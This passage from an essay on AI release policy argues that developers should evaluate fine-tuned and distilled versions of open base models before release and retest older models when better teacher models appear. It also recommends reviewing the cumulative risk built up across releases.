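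The essay's author replied to the objection that the most capable version doesn't exist yet by saying that companies sometimes have specialized versions in house and don't test those either. Testing these versions is an easy improvement for base models. A developer that has already trained a reasoning model on the same base should test it before releasing the base, even if it never plans to publish the reasoning model. Training for a specific hazard takes more money, data and expertise than a general fine-tune, and makes most sense for a model that does well after the general one.

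Whichever version the evaluator tests, the result will go out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after a material change in their own training data, methods or tools. For a base model already in circulation, the important change may be that someone else publishes a better teacher model. The teacher's own benchmark scores are an unreliable trigger for a new test, since QwQ was a better teacher than R1 even though R1 is the stronger model. A better trigger would be the new teacher's students outscoring earlier students on public science tests.

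Retesting cannot undo a model's release, but it can warn defenders and inform the developer's next decision. It would also help address the gradual build-up of risk across releases that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the total risk as well as the risk added by the latest release. Older models need retesting along with the new one, because a better teacher model raises the worst-case capability of models that people downloaded long ago.
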